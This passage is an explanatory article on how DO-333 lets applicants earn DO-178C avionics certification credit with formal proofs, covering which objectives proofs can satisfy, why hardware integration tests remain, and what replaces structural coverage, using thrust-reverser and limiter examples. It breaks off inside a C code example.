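# Formal methods credit under DO-333 in avionics software certification

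## What must avionics software show before it is approved?

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities use to approve the software aboard civil aircraft. Its December 2011 supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, which are mathematical analyses that establish a fact about every possible run of a program, whereas a test establishes it for only one run. A company that follows DO-333 can offer such an analysis in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C otherwise calls for. An activity earns certification credit when the authority accepts that it satisfies a particular objective of the standard. Most of the objectives date from a time when reviews and tests were the only evidence anyone expected, but a proof must still satisfy them to earn credit.

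### Authorities, applicants and objectives

Before a new type of aircraft can enter service, an authority must issue a type certificate, which attests that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company that asks for approval, called the applicant, is the manufacturer of the aircraft or engine, or the supplier of a piece of equipment that has its own approval. For software, *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025), a guide from a vendor of compilers and proof tools, describes DO-178C as the primary document behind these approvals.

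No law obliges an applicant to use DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of showing compliance with the rules, but lets an applicant propose another if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. The American counterpart, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), says the same, but adds that an applicant who chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects.

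DO-178C consists largely of objectives, which are things the applicant must show, and it leaves the choice of method open. One objective is that the source code complies with the requirements written for it. The applicant proposes a plan that matches each objective with an activity, then carries out the activities and keeps the records for the authority to inspect. However, Pothon and Ochem warn that a technique accepted on one project may not be accepted on another, and that the amount of justification an auditor wants depends partly on the auditor's background.

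How many objectives apply depends on what an error could do. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns each software component a level:

- Level A: an error could cause the loss of the aircraft.
- Level B: an error could seriously injure or kill some of the people aboard, or sharply reduce the crew's ability to cope.
- Level C: an error could cut safety margins significantly or add significantly to the crew's workload.
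- Level D: an error would be a minor nuisance to safety.
- Level E: an error would have no safety effect, and the standard's objectives do not apply.

The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a talk by Joyce (2011), a member of the group that drafted DO-333.

### One requirement, from the aircraft to the binary

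Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, but they are dangerous in the air. Suppose, in a much simplified example, that the aircraft's systems engineers write the requirement that the reversers must not deploy in flight. This is a system requirement, which the software team receives as an input.

The team first turns it into a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this example, the software must command deployment only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the pilot has pulled the reverser lever. The team then designs the software architecture (which functions exist and how they exchange data) and writes low-level requirements detailed enough to program from directly. In the example, the lever's position arrives as a number from 0 to 100. A value from 50 to 100 counts as pulled, and any other value, including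 one below 0 or above 100, does not. The function returns true when `on_ground` and `pulled` are both true, and false otherwise. A programmer writes a few lines of C that end in `return on_ground && pulled;`, where `&&` means "and". A compiler and a linker turn the C into executable object code, the binary that engineers load into the aircraft's computer.

The threshold of 50 does not come from any higher-level requirement. Engineers call a requirement like this a derived requirement and send it back to the safety specialists, who check that it does not make the system less safe.

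Each of these products must be verified, and the standard recognises three ways to do it. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the same drafting group, describes the scheme in DO-178B, and DO-178C kept its outline. In a review, people read the product and give a qualitative judgement; an analysis gives a repeatable assessment; and a test runs the program. Reviews and analyses are used for the requirements, architecture and source code, and tests are used for the executable.

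Reviewers check that the high-level requirement complies with the system requirement and can be traced to and from it. They also check that it is accurate, consistent with the other requirements, feasible on the target computer and verifiable. A good reviewer would ask whether "weight on the wheels" captures "not in flight", since an aircraft can bounce on landing. Reviewers check the low-level requirements in nearly the same way, but against the high-level ones. The architecture has its own objective, partitioning integrity, which means that a fault in one part of the software cannot affect a part that the design keeps separate.

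The source code must comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture, trace to the requirements and follow the project's coding rules. It must also be accurate and consistent. This covers run-time errors, which are operations such as division by zero that leave the program's behaviour undefined. The team then tests the executable against both the low-level and the high-level requirements and confirms that it works on the target computer.

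The annex lists the objectives in numbered tables, which later discussions of formal methods often cite. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) describes the tables in DO-178B: Table A-3 holds the objectives for high-level requirements, A-4 those for design, A-5 those for source code and A-6 those for the executable. Table A-7 concerns the verification itself and whether it was sufficient.

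All of these checks compare the output of a step with its input. DO-178B covers the correct and robust implementation of requirements that come from outside, and Joyce stresses that it is therefore not a safety standard. A separate safety process has to get those requirements right. If the system requirement about the reversers were wrong, the software could meet every objective and still do the wrong thing, even with a proof that it met its requirements.

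### Tests and structural coverage

Testers derive their cases from the requirements, not from the code, because a test written to match the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does. Normal-range tests use valid inputs. For the reverser function, testers would put the aircraft on the ground and set the lever to 49, 50 and 100, expecting deployment in the last two cases. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a reading of 130 from a faulty sensor, in which case the reversers must stay shut.

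Under DO-178C, the team uses two coverage analyses to determine whether it has tested enough. Requirements-based coverage analysis confirms that test cases exist for every requirement. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercise.

Somebody has to explain any gap in structural coverage. According to Brown and colleagues, the main explanations are a missing test case, a missing requirement, dead code (no requirement calls for it and it never runs) and deactivated code (it is there on purpose but not for use in this configuration). Suppose a programmer had left in a maintenance switch that opens the reversers regardless of the wheels. No requirement mentions the switch, so no requirement-based test would set it, and the unexercised branch would show up in the coverage measurement. Joyce calls the absence of such unintended functionality a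 very significant goal of the standard. He also lists harmless causes of gaps, such as defensive code against errors that testers cannot easily provoke.

The measure gets stricter as the level rises. Level D has no structural coverage objective. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also drive every decision, meaning every true-or-false expression on which the program acts, to both outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, usually MC/DC. A condition is an elementary part of a decision, such as `on_ground`. Under MC/DC the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. For the two-condition decision `on_ground && pulled`, three tests are enough:

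| Test | `on_ground` | `pulled` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false |

Between tests 1 and 2 only `pulled` changes, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for `on_ground`.

The extra strictness catches mistakes that decision coverage can miss. Decision coverage needs only one true outcome and one false one, so test 1 plus a test with both conditions false would be enough. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass, but pulling the lever in flight could open the reversers. Test 3 would expose the error. MC/DC also needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. For a decision with ten independent conditions, it needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

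Even tests that achieve full MC/DC only sample the program's behaviour. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10^19 input pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Brown and colleagues note that a finite set of test cases cannot in general verify an "always" or "never" requirement, and "the reversers never deploy in flight" is such a requirement. Testing is also expensive. According to Wiels and colleagues, verification and validation account for more than half of the development cost of critical software, and companies still do both mostly by simulation and test.

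### Three families of formal analysis

Brown and colleagues report that the draft of DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis carried out on a formal model. A model is formal if its notation has a mathematically defined syntax and semantics, so that every well-formed statement has exactly one meaning. Requirements can be such a model, and so can source code if the language, or the subset in use, is exactly defined. The analyses fall into three families, though Wiels and colleagues observe that the boundaries between them have blurred.

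Deductive methods prove a property as a mathematical theorem. For the reverser function, the theorem would be that, for every value of `on_ground` and every lever position, the function returns true exactly when the low-level requirement specifies. Engineers usually build the proof with a theorem prover, either automatically or with human guidance. A proof can be hard and sometimes impossible to find, but checking a finished one by machine is usually trivial.

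Model checking explores all the possible behaviours of a model to see whether a property holds in each. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps leading to the failure. For example, the aircraft touches down, the pilot pulls the lever, the aircraft bounces, and the thrust reversers stay open in the air. Counterexamples can be hard to interpret. When Wiels and colleagues worked out how to apply model checking to models in SCADE, a design language for control systems, they spent a lot of time understanding the counterexamples and devised a tool to extract the meaningful information. The number of states can also exceed what the model checker can handle, in which case it produces no result.

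Abstract interpretation replaces the exact values in a program with a simpler description that covers them all, such as an interval, and computes with that. If a reading lies between 0 and 100 and the program multiplies it by 300, the result lies between 0 and 30,000. A signed 16-bit number can hold values up to 32,767, so the multiplication can never overflow. Once an engineer has set it up, the analysis runs automatically. Companies use it to check for run-time errors and to analyze properties such as stack size.

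DO-333 accepts only sound analyses, which never report a property as true when it may be false. A sound analysis may still warn of errors that cannot occur. For example, if x is between 0 and 100, the expression x − x + 1 always equals 1, but an analyser that tracks only intervals computes a range from −99 to 101. If the program divides by the result, the analyser warns of a possible division by zero because the range includes zero. An engineer has to spend some time on the false warning, but it endangers nobody. Unsound tools can be excellent at finding bugs, and many are in daily use, but they may miss errors, so an applicant cannot use a clean result from one as proof. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it may have bugs, which is why tool qualification provides separate evidence about the tool itself.

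### From alternative method to supplement

DO-178B, issued in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as one possible alternative method. According to Joyce, it was entirely up to the applicant to convince the authority that the method deserved credit. Companies complained, and Joyce quotes one comment from the file that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. Airbus won credit for proofs on its A380 under these rules, though apparently with some effort.

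RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, write the standard jointly, and EUROCAE publishes the same texts under its own numbers. In December 2004 they approved a joint committee to revise DO-178B. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) reports that the aim was to do so "without raising the bar", since the old edition had struck a fair balance between effort and confidence. A subgroup on formal methods included aircraft makers and their suppliers, toolmakers, researchers from NASA and the French aerospace laboratory Onera, and staff of the FAA and EASA. According to Joyce, the full committee approved the subgroup's text in 2010. The Federal Register's *RTCA Program Management Committee* (2011), a meeting notice from September of that year, lists the final draft among the papers for RTCA's approval.

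RTCA issued DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, on 13 December 2011, the same day as DO-178C. EASA treats it as equivalent to its European counterpart, ED-216, dated 1 January 2012. The supplement adds, modifies and replaces objectives of the core standard. An applicant uses DO-333 together with DO-178C, and the plan must state which objectives from each document apply to each component.

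The 2011 editions of DO-178C and DO-333 remain current in December 2026, and no published work programme includes a revision of either. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the page of the working group that now maintains the standards with RTCA, lists new editions of the tool qualification document and the supporting information for 2029 and of the model-based development supplement for 2030. A June status report from the FAA (2026) shows work on DO-395, a new supplement for off-the-shelf and open-source software, and a planned update of the FAA's own circular to go with it.

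Corrections to DO-333 have been small. RTCA's Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group with EUROCAE, points to errata for DO-178C but none for DO-333. It has published two papers specifically on DO-333, one about missing references in the annex tables and the other about the objectives for executable object code. These papers are informational and have no official force, so an applicant seeking credit for a proof today works from the 2011 text.

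## Which objectives can a proof satisfy, and which still need tests?

DO-333 keeps the annex tables of DO-178C and adds FM to their numbers, so Table FM.A-3 covers the high-level requirements, as Table A-3 does. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) quotes a passage of the published supplement that allows applicants to use formal methods to "partially address a small set of objectives" or as the main evidence for many. In the 2010 draft that Brown and colleagues describe, any requirement left in prose stays under the rules of the core standard.

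Proof is easiest to use for verification done before the program runs, where it adds to the analyses applicants already use. It is harder to use for the executable, because DO-178B expected applicants to test executables.

### Requirements, architecture and source code

Tables FM.A-3 to FM.A-5 repeat much the same kinds of objective for each product.

In the draft, a formal analysis can show that one level complies with the level above if the team has modelled both formally. The analysis proves that anything that satisfies the lower level also satisfies the upper one. In the reverser example, once an engineer has formally defined "pulled" and "on the ground", the prover can show that the function's low-level requirement implies its high-level one.

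Proof has earned credit at the bottom step, from low-level requirements to code. *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, a survey by Wiels from about 2013, lists proofs about source code as in use at Level A, whereas model checking of design models had not yet earned credit. For a source-code proof, engineers usually write the low-level requirement as a contract, with a precondition that defines what the function may assume and a postcondition that defines what it must deliver. In SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with its own prover, the contract is part of the source text.

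A proof cannot settle whether a derived requirement, such as the lever threshold of 50, should exist. A prover can confirm that the code switches at 50, but it has nothing to compare that number against. Brown and colleagues leave it to reviewers to decide whether a derived requirement is correctly defined and has a reason behind it.

Traceability requires every requirement to lead to something at the next level down. A compliance proof also shows this, because it would fail if the designers had ignored a requirement. Every item must also serve something at the level above. In the draft, an applicant can show this by proving that each item is necessary, for example by removing a low-level requirement and checking whether the high-level requirements still follow from the rest. If they do, somebody has to explain what the removed requirement is for. In SPARK, where the contract sits next to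 the code, Pothon and Ochem regard the trace between the two as implicit.

**Accuracy and consistency.** A formal notation removes ambiguity, although an unambiguous requirement can still be wrong. A tool can also check whether requirements conflict, and conflicts are more dangerous in a proof than in a test. Suppose one requirement counts a lever reading of 130 as pulled and another does not. A tester who tries 130 will see one of the two fail. A prover that takes both as premises can derive anything from the contradiction, including that the reversers never open in flight. In the draft, the team therefore resolves any inconsistency before further analysis.

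For source code, this objective is more concrete. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a page from an analysis tool vendor, says it includes worst-case execution time, stack usage and run-time errors. Pothon and Ochem show how many checks a single line of Ada can need, using the example `Arr (Index) := (X * Y) / Z;`. A reviewer has to establish that all four variables have values, that the index lies inside the array, that the multiplication does not overflow, that Z is not zero and that the result fits the type of the array's elements. Doing this by hand for a whole program is tedious. The SPARK prover checks every one of these conditions and reports any that might not hold.

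To assess **compatibility with the target computer**, a formal analysis can look for conflicts between a requirement and a formal description of the computer, such as a required response within 10 milliseconds on a processor that needs 15. The result can be no more accurate than that description, and for response times the analysis also needs the worst-case execution time of the tasks involved.

**Verifiability.** In the draft, being able to write a requirement in the formal notation is evidence that it is verifiable, as is being able to write a test case for it.

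**Conformance to standards.** A syntax checker can reject badly formed formulas, and other tools can limit how complex formulas become. Reviewers still check the rules that no tool can, such as the rule that names should be meaningful.

**Algorithm aspects.** The team must show that its chosen calculations are accurate enough. Rounding makes this difficult. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, and such errors can grow in a control program. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, a 2009 paper by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues from Airbus and Onera, describes the usual approach as dedicated tests on real hardware and a manual analysis of the rounding errors. A sound analyser could already do the manual analysis for libraries of basic operators.

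The architecture has most of the same objectives, and formal analysis can check its declared data flow. Pothon and Ochem give the example of a procedure that calibrates a probe. Its contract declares that it uses one global variable, the table of probes, and that the table's new contents depend only on its old contents and three parameters. The prover reports an error if the procedure uses any other global variable. According to Joyce, the draft also allowed formal analysis for partitioning integrity. This is hard to prove because it covers a component's processor time as well as its code, data, inputs and outputs.

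### Turning a sentence into a formula

Tables FM.A-3 to FM.A-5 also contain objectives about the formal work itself, which Pothon and Ochem list. The formalisation of the requirements and the analysis cases and procedures must be correct, and the team must justify the method and explain any discrepancies in the results.

This last objective applies whenever someone translates a prose requirement into a formal notation. The draft, as quoted by Joyce, requires the applicant to show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal one. A representation is conservative if everything true of it is also true of the original.

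Confusing "when" with "only when" while formalising a requirement can cause a serious error. Suppose the software may command the thrust reversers to deploy *only when* the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. An engineer might mistakenly formalise this as "`on_ground && pulled` implies `deploy`". That formula requires deployment when both conditions hold, but it does not restrict deployment in other cases. A function that consists of `return true;` satisfies it, so a prover would accept a program that opens the reversers in flight. The correct formula is "`deploy` implies `on_ground && pulled`".

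A simplified example in Pothon and Ochem's guide has a similar gap. A procedure is meant to replace every occurrence of the value X in an array with Y. Its postcondition requires every element that held X to hold Y afterwards, but it does not mention the other elements, so a procedure that wrote Y into the whole array would also satisfy it.

Joyce gives the example of a system that switches a power supply on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer wants to simplify a model of the system by leaving out y. In one simplified version, the power goes off after z and stays off until the next x. This is false of the real system, where y can turn the power back on, so someone who relied on the model could prove that the supply is dead when it is live. A model in which the power might return at any moment after z would be conservative. It would support fewer conclusions, but all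 would hold for the real system.

Whether a formula can safely be stronger or weaker than the prose requirement therefore depends on how the proof uses it. If engineers prove that code satisfies the formula, it must be at least as strong as the prose, but if they use it as a premise, it must be no stronger. A high-level requirement can be both a goal for the low-level requirements and a premise in the argument that the system requirements hold. In that case, the formula and the prose must match exactly in meaning.

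No tool can compare a requirement with its formula by itself, because the requirement is written in prose. The draft supplement warned that a large gap between the two might be difficult to review. Joyce found it unclear how a team could acceptably show that a model is conservative. He also pointed out that engineers often build non-conservative models on purpose, because they are good at finding bugs. For the published supplement, Pothon and Ochem still call for a manual review of requirements translated into SPARK contracts.

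Translating requirements into formulas has some value even before anyone proves anything. Brown and colleagues observe that most errors in software development now come from requirements, and that writing a formula forces the author to ask questions that would otherwise come up only during coding.

### Which tests of the executable can a proof replace?

Table FM.A-6 has five objectives for the executable object code:

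1. It complies with the high-level requirements.
2. It is robust with respect to the high-level requirements.
3. It complies with the low-level requirements.
4. It is robust with respect to the low-level requirements.
5. It is compatible with the target computer.

Using formal methods does not change these objectives, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). The extra objective about the formal method goes into Table FM.A-7 instead.

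Engineers can prove properties of the executable in two ways. They can run an analyser directly on the binary, which suits properties such as stack usage. To prove what a function computes, they usually work from the source code and then show property preservation, meaning that the proven result still holds after compilation.

Testers need separate cases for normal inputs (compliance) and abnormal ones (robustness), but a proof covers every input that the precondition allows. If the precondition of a thrust reverser function allows any integer as a lever reading, one proof covers 50, 100 and the faulty 130. If an engineer narrows the precondition to readings from 0 to 100, the proof no longer covers 130, and something else must stop that value from reaching the function.

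How to handle a bad value depends on its source, which Pothon and Ochem classify as internal or external. If a defect elsewhere in the program produces the value, the prover cannot show that the caller respects the precondition, and it reports this. If a broken sensor or a mistaken operator produces it, the requirements have to state what the software should do, because an engineer cannot prove a response that nobody has specified.

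#### Low-level requirements

Proof has had most of its success with objectives 3 and 4. Airbus calls its technique unit proof because it replaces unit testing. According to Moy and Ledinot, it has replaced both normal-range and robustness tests against low-level requirements for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. They describe both kinds of test as manually intensive, so replacing them saves labor.

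Airbus's unit proof does not cover run-time errors. This affects more than robustness, because a theorem about a function's result may not hold after such an error. Souyris and colleagues therefore require additional work, either with tools or by hand, whenever a proof technique does not rule out undefined behaviour. The SPARK prover checks both the contracts and the absence of run-time errors.

Some functions are impractical to prove because they are written in a language the prover does not support, are too complex, or would take more work to finish proving than to test. The team can test those functions and prove the others, because the proof of a caller relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls. Pothon and Ochem call this hybrid verification. It complicates coverage analysis, since structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

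#### High-level requirements

DO-333 allows proof for objectives 1 and 2 as well. Wiels lists tests against high-level requirements among the tests that formal analysis might replace. Moy and Ledinot give the example of a requirement that the program is never in a certain error state. An engineer can write this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and check it with an analyser.

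Companies have found it much harder to verify high-level requirements by proof, because such a requirement usually depends on many functions working together. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective industrial technique for proving that a whole avionics program in C meets its requirements. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in prose and verifies them with integration tests.

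Those tests can also catch errors that unit proof misses. Souyris and colleagues describe one kind, in which a function calls another based on a wrong assumption about what it does. Suppose the function that reads the wheel sensor returns true for "airborne", but the reverser function interprets true as "on the ground". Each function can satisfy its own contract, but together they would open the reversers in flight. A test of the combined functions would reveal the mistake.

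### Tests that still have to run on the hardware

In 2010, when DO-333 was still a draft, Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always be mandatory and would be the primary means of verifying the executable. Later accounts of the published supplement confirm that testing remains mandatory. Wiels concludes that "testing will always be required", and NASA slides describe the supplement as allowing formal methods to replace some, but not all, testing. DO-333 contains a worked example of unit proof, and Pothon and Ochem quote its statement that functional tests are "always required to establish correctness of the overall system".

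These accounts do not repeat that testing must be the *primary* means. AbsInt says the executable needs testing or formal analysis, and the passage that Moy and Ledinot quote allows formal methods to be the primary evidence for many objectives. The 2010 paper includes the same passage in its conclusion, so its authors evidently saw no contradiction. They probably expected tests to remain the main evidence for the executable as a whole, while proof could replace tests for particular objectives, as happened at Airbus with the low-level requirements.

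#### Hardware/software integration

Wiels states that formal analysis cannot replace hardware/software integration tests, which run the program on the flight computer, or one very like it, with its real inputs and outputs. A proof cannot replace these tests because it is about a model. According to DO-333, as quoted by AbsInt, formal methods give comprehensive assurance "only for those aspects that are formalized in the formal model".

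If someone wires the wheel sensor backwards, `on_ground` will be true in the air. The aircraft is then dangerous even though the proof of the reverser function is still valid.

AbsInt gives incorrect interrupt handling and transient hardware faults as further reasons for tests. An interrupt makes the processor suspend one task to run another. If the second task changes a variable that the first was using, the first may compute a wrong result, even if a proof correctly showed that it works when undisturbed. A transient fault might flip a bit in memory, but a proof about source code normally assumes that a variable keeps the value the program gave it.

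Pothon and Ochem's SPARK translation of the worked example in DO-333 illustrates how a test can find an error that a proof misses. The function checks that a zone of flash memory is blank, meaning that every location holds the value 0xFF (255, or eight binary ones). The prover confirms the postcondition, but the translated code reads the memory in 32-bit words and compares each word with 0xFF. Erasing an ordinary flash chip sets every bit to one, so a blank word holds 0xFFFFFFFF. The function would therefore report a failure on a blank chip, as its contract requires. The code is only an illustration. A careful review of the formalisation might catch the error, and running the function once on a real blank chip certainly would.

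#### Requirements in prose

Airbus's integration tests against its informal high-level requirements include checks of timing and of properties that depend on the hardware. If a company formalised all of these requirements and found a way to prove them, it would no longer need tests to verify them, but it would still need the hardware/software integration tests.

#### Faults in the hardware itself

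Souyris and colleagues add a reason to keep some tests that is unrelated to the software objectives. A manufacturer developing a new aircraft often develops both the flight control computers and their software almost from scratch. The large software test campaigns then run on new hardware and reveal defects in it, so the hardware matures earlier. A company that replaced all those tests with proofs would lose this benefit.

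The paper gives no figures for how many hardware defects are found this way. DO-178C does not require software tests to find them, and a company could in principle design other tests for the hardware. Even so, the paper treats the point as serious enough to conclude that testing would not shrink to the hardware/software integration tests alone. It predicts a compromise that uses proof for its automation and thorough coverage, and tests because they run the real program on the real machine.

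### Does analysis of execution time and stack usage replace tests?

Sources differ on whether formal methods can replace tests for worst-case execution time and stack usage. Brown and colleagues say they can under the draft. Moy and Ledinot, writing about Airbus after publication, state that such analysis "isn't seen as an alternative to testing". Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Virginie Wiels of Onera co-wrote both papers, so the papers are probably counting different things rather than disagreeing.

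Worst-case execution time is the longest time that a task can ever take. Along with stack usage, it falls under the accuracy and consistency of the source code, an objective in Table A-5 that applicants traditionally meet by review and analysis. A tool that computes an upper bound therefore replaces an engineer's analysis rather than a functional test. Souyris and colleagues describe static analysers as replacing or strengthening "intellectual analyses". Moy and Ledinot's article is about unit proof, which does remove functional tests, and this would explain why they set the other analyses aside.

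Both quantities also depend on the compiler, the linker and the processor, so AbsInt notes that the applicant must consider them for the executable too, where DO-333 again allows formal analysis. Without an analyser, a team might run the program many times, record the longest run and add a margin. A computed bound can replace those measurements, which is presumably what Brown and colleagues had in mind. The bound is also better evidence, because measurements cover only the runs that were made.

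The two accounts lead an applicant to much the same plan. The applicant can claim credit for the computed bounds but should not expect them to remove any functional tests. It will also keep some timing checks in its integration tests, as Airbus does.

### Objective by objective

The table leaves out the general duty to justify the formal method and its assumptions, which applies wherever an applicant uses a proof.

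| Objective | Can a proof satisfy it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements, architecture and source code (FM.A-3 to FM.A-5)** | | |
| Compliance with the level above | Yes, if both levels are formal | Review of derived requirements |
| Traceability | Yes, in both directions | Review of derived requirements, which have no parent |
| Accuracy and consistency of requirements | Yes, for ambiguity and conflicts | Review of whether the requirement is the right one |
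| Accuracy and consistency of source code | Yes, for run-time errors, stack usage and execution time | Analysis of the binary for stack usage and execution time |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Partly | An accurate description of the computer |
| Verifiability | Yes, for anything in the formal notation | Ordinary review of whatever remains in prose |
| Conformance to standards | Partly, with automatic checkers | Review of rules that no tool can check |
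| Algorithm aspects | Yes, if the team has modelled the algorithm | Usually tests of numerical accuracy on hardware |
| Partitioning integrity | Yes, according to the draft | Tests of any hardware protection it relies on |
| Correct formalisation of requirements | No, if the original is in prose | Comparison of the formula with the prose by people |
| **Executable object code (FM.A-6)** | | |
| Compliance with low-level requirements | Yes | Property preservation and a substitute for structural coverage |
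| Robustness with low-level requirements | Yes | The same, and a separate check for run-time errors if the proof omits them |
| Compliance with high-level requirements | In principle | Integration tests wherever the requirements are informal |
| Robustness with high-level requirements | In principle | Integration tests wherever the requirements are informal |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Partly, through bounds on time and stack | Hardware/software integration tests |

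## What replaces code coverage when a function is proved and not tested?

When a team proves a function instead of testing it, there are no test runs on which to measure structural coverage. A similar measure for proofs, such as the share of statements that the proof took into account, would be useless because a proof covers every path and every permitted input. Every successful proof would score 100%, even the proof of a requirement too weak to be worth proving. Brown and colleagues, describing the draft supplement, call metrics such as MC/DC "not meaningful" for judging a formal analysis. The drafting group instead looked for other ways to find the faults that structural coverage exists to find.

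### Three faults behind a coverage gap

A gap in structural coverage can point to weak tests, a missing requirement or extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for, including dead code. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, the team can resolve the gap by adding the test, writing the requirement and testing it, or removing the code. If the code is only deactivated, the team has to show that it runs in some configuration.

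For proved functions, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities. The team must show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flow and no extraneous code. Pothon and Ochem list these activities under objectives FM 5 to FM 8 of Table FM.A-7. The structural coverage objectives are objectives 5 to 8 of Table A-7 in the core standard.

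### A limiter with three cases

Control software often has to keep a command within limits, for example to stop it from driving a control surface too far. Suppose a function receives a command `x` and two limits, `lo` and `hi`. Its contract has the precondition that `lo` is not greater than `hi`, and it defines the result in three cases:

| Case | Condition | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Below | `x < lo` | `lo` |
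| Inside | `lo <= x` and `x <= hi` | `x` |
| Above | `x > hi` | `hi` |

A programmer implements it in C:

```c
int limit(int x, int lo, int hi) {
    if (x < lo) return lo;
    if (x > hi) return hi;
    return x;
}
```

With limits of −30 and 30, three tests at −40, 0 and 40 execute every statement and exercise both outcomes of both decisions. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also achieve MC/DC. They would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly typed `x > hi + 1`, which would let a command of 31 through. A good tester would try 31 anyway, but full coverage does not require it.

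### Complete coverage of each requirement

A proof removes the problem of weak tests. With the mistyped condition, the prover cannot establish the "above" case, because the function returns 31 where the contract requires 30. The team still has to confirm that every requirement has a formal analysis, just as it would with tests.

In the rest of this activity, the team must identify and verify assumptions. The proof of the limiter assumes that `lo` does not exceed `hi`. If another function passes the limits in the wrong order, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that call.

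Covering each requirement cannot reveal what the requirements leave out. If the contract has no "above" case, the prover has nothing to check there.

### Completeness of the set of requirements

Moy and Ledinot report that, under DO-333, the requirements for a function that is proved and not tested must specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output.

#### A missing case

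Suppose the designer forgets the "above" case. The prover can still prove the two remaining cases, whatever the function returns for a command of 31 with limits of −30 and 30. To check completeness, the team uses the prover to show that every permitted input falls under at least one case. For the limiter, this means proving that whenever `lo <= hi`, either `x < lo` or `lo <= x <= hi`. The proof fails, and the command of 31 is a counterexample.

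Structural coverage finds this fault only if the programmer wrote code for the missing case. Tests based on the other two cases would then leave `return hi;` unexecuted. If the programmer followed the faulty requirements and left that line out, the same tests would reach 100% coverage of a function with no upper limit. The completeness check does not depend on the code, so it finds the missing case either way.

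It can also find cases that are easy to overlook. If `x` were a floating-point number, a failed calculation could produce the value "not a number". Every ordinary comparison with that value is false, so none of the three cases would apply. A prover that models this value would report the gap, and the designer would have to decide what the limiter should return.

#### Overlapping cases

According to Moy and Ledinot, a team can meet the demand about inputs by checking that the cases cover all input conditions and do not overlap. Overlapping cases are dangerous when they require different outputs.

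In the limiter, this happens if the designer forgets the precondition. If the command is 5, `lo` is 10 and `hi` is 0, the result must be 10 because the command is below `lo`, and 0 because it is above `hi`. No function can return both, so the prover would fail on any implementation. The conflict is harder to notice if the team tests the limiter instead of proving it and never tries reversed limits. The proof of a caller that passes such limits would then rest on contradictory premises and be worthless.

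Some overlaps are harmless. If the designer wrote the "below" condition as `x <= lo`, an input equal to `lo` would fall under two cases, but both would require the same result. A strict check for disjoint cases would still report the overlap, and the designer would have to change the condition.

Airbus uses such contracts for real software. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) includes one for a function that reports the state of a data transfer. The function reads a "busy" bit and an "error" bit from the hardware. If the channel is busy, it must report "busy". If the channel is not busy, it must report an error when the error bit is set and success when it is not. Each of the four combinations of bits falls under exactly one case. If the error case omitted the "not busy" condition, the contract would require two different answers when both bits were set. Airbus's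 proof tool checks that every possible state on entry falls under at least one case, and the company uses this check even for functions it later tests.

#### Outputs that the contract leaves open

The demand about outputs is harder to check automatically. Suppose the limiter also sets a flag to tell the crew it has cut back a command. If the "inside" case does not mention the flag, the function could leave it on after the command has returned to normal. Moy and Ledinot suggest a simple check that every case names every output, which would find this omission.

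However, a case can name an output without fixing its value. For example, a contract might have a single case that requires the result to lie between `lo` and `hi`. This contract covers every input and names the output, but a function that ignored the pilot's command and always returned `lo` would satisfy it. Airbus therefore has people read the contracts to confirm that they specify the value of each output under each condition.

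Dassault-Aviation tried formal analysis on the flight control software of its Falcon jets and relied entirely on reviewers to check completeness. The reviewers examined a few hundred assertions about the software's robustness, 90% of which only stated that a value lay in some interval.

#### Requirements that nobody thought of

No check finds a requirement that nobody thought of. Suppose the limiter should also stop a command from jumping from −30 to 30 in a single step, because the sudden movement could damage the aircraft. If nobody wrote that down, the three cases are still complete and disjoint, the proof still succeeds, and the surface can move abruptly from one stop to the other. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Structural coverage would not help either, because none of the code deals with the speed of the change. Someone who knows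 the aircraft has to notice the omission, perhaps in a review or a simulator.

### Unintended data flow

A contract about the result leaves room for side effects. Suppose a programmer adds a line to the limiter while debugging and forgets to remove it:

```c
int limit(int x, int lo, int hi) {
    gain = 0;
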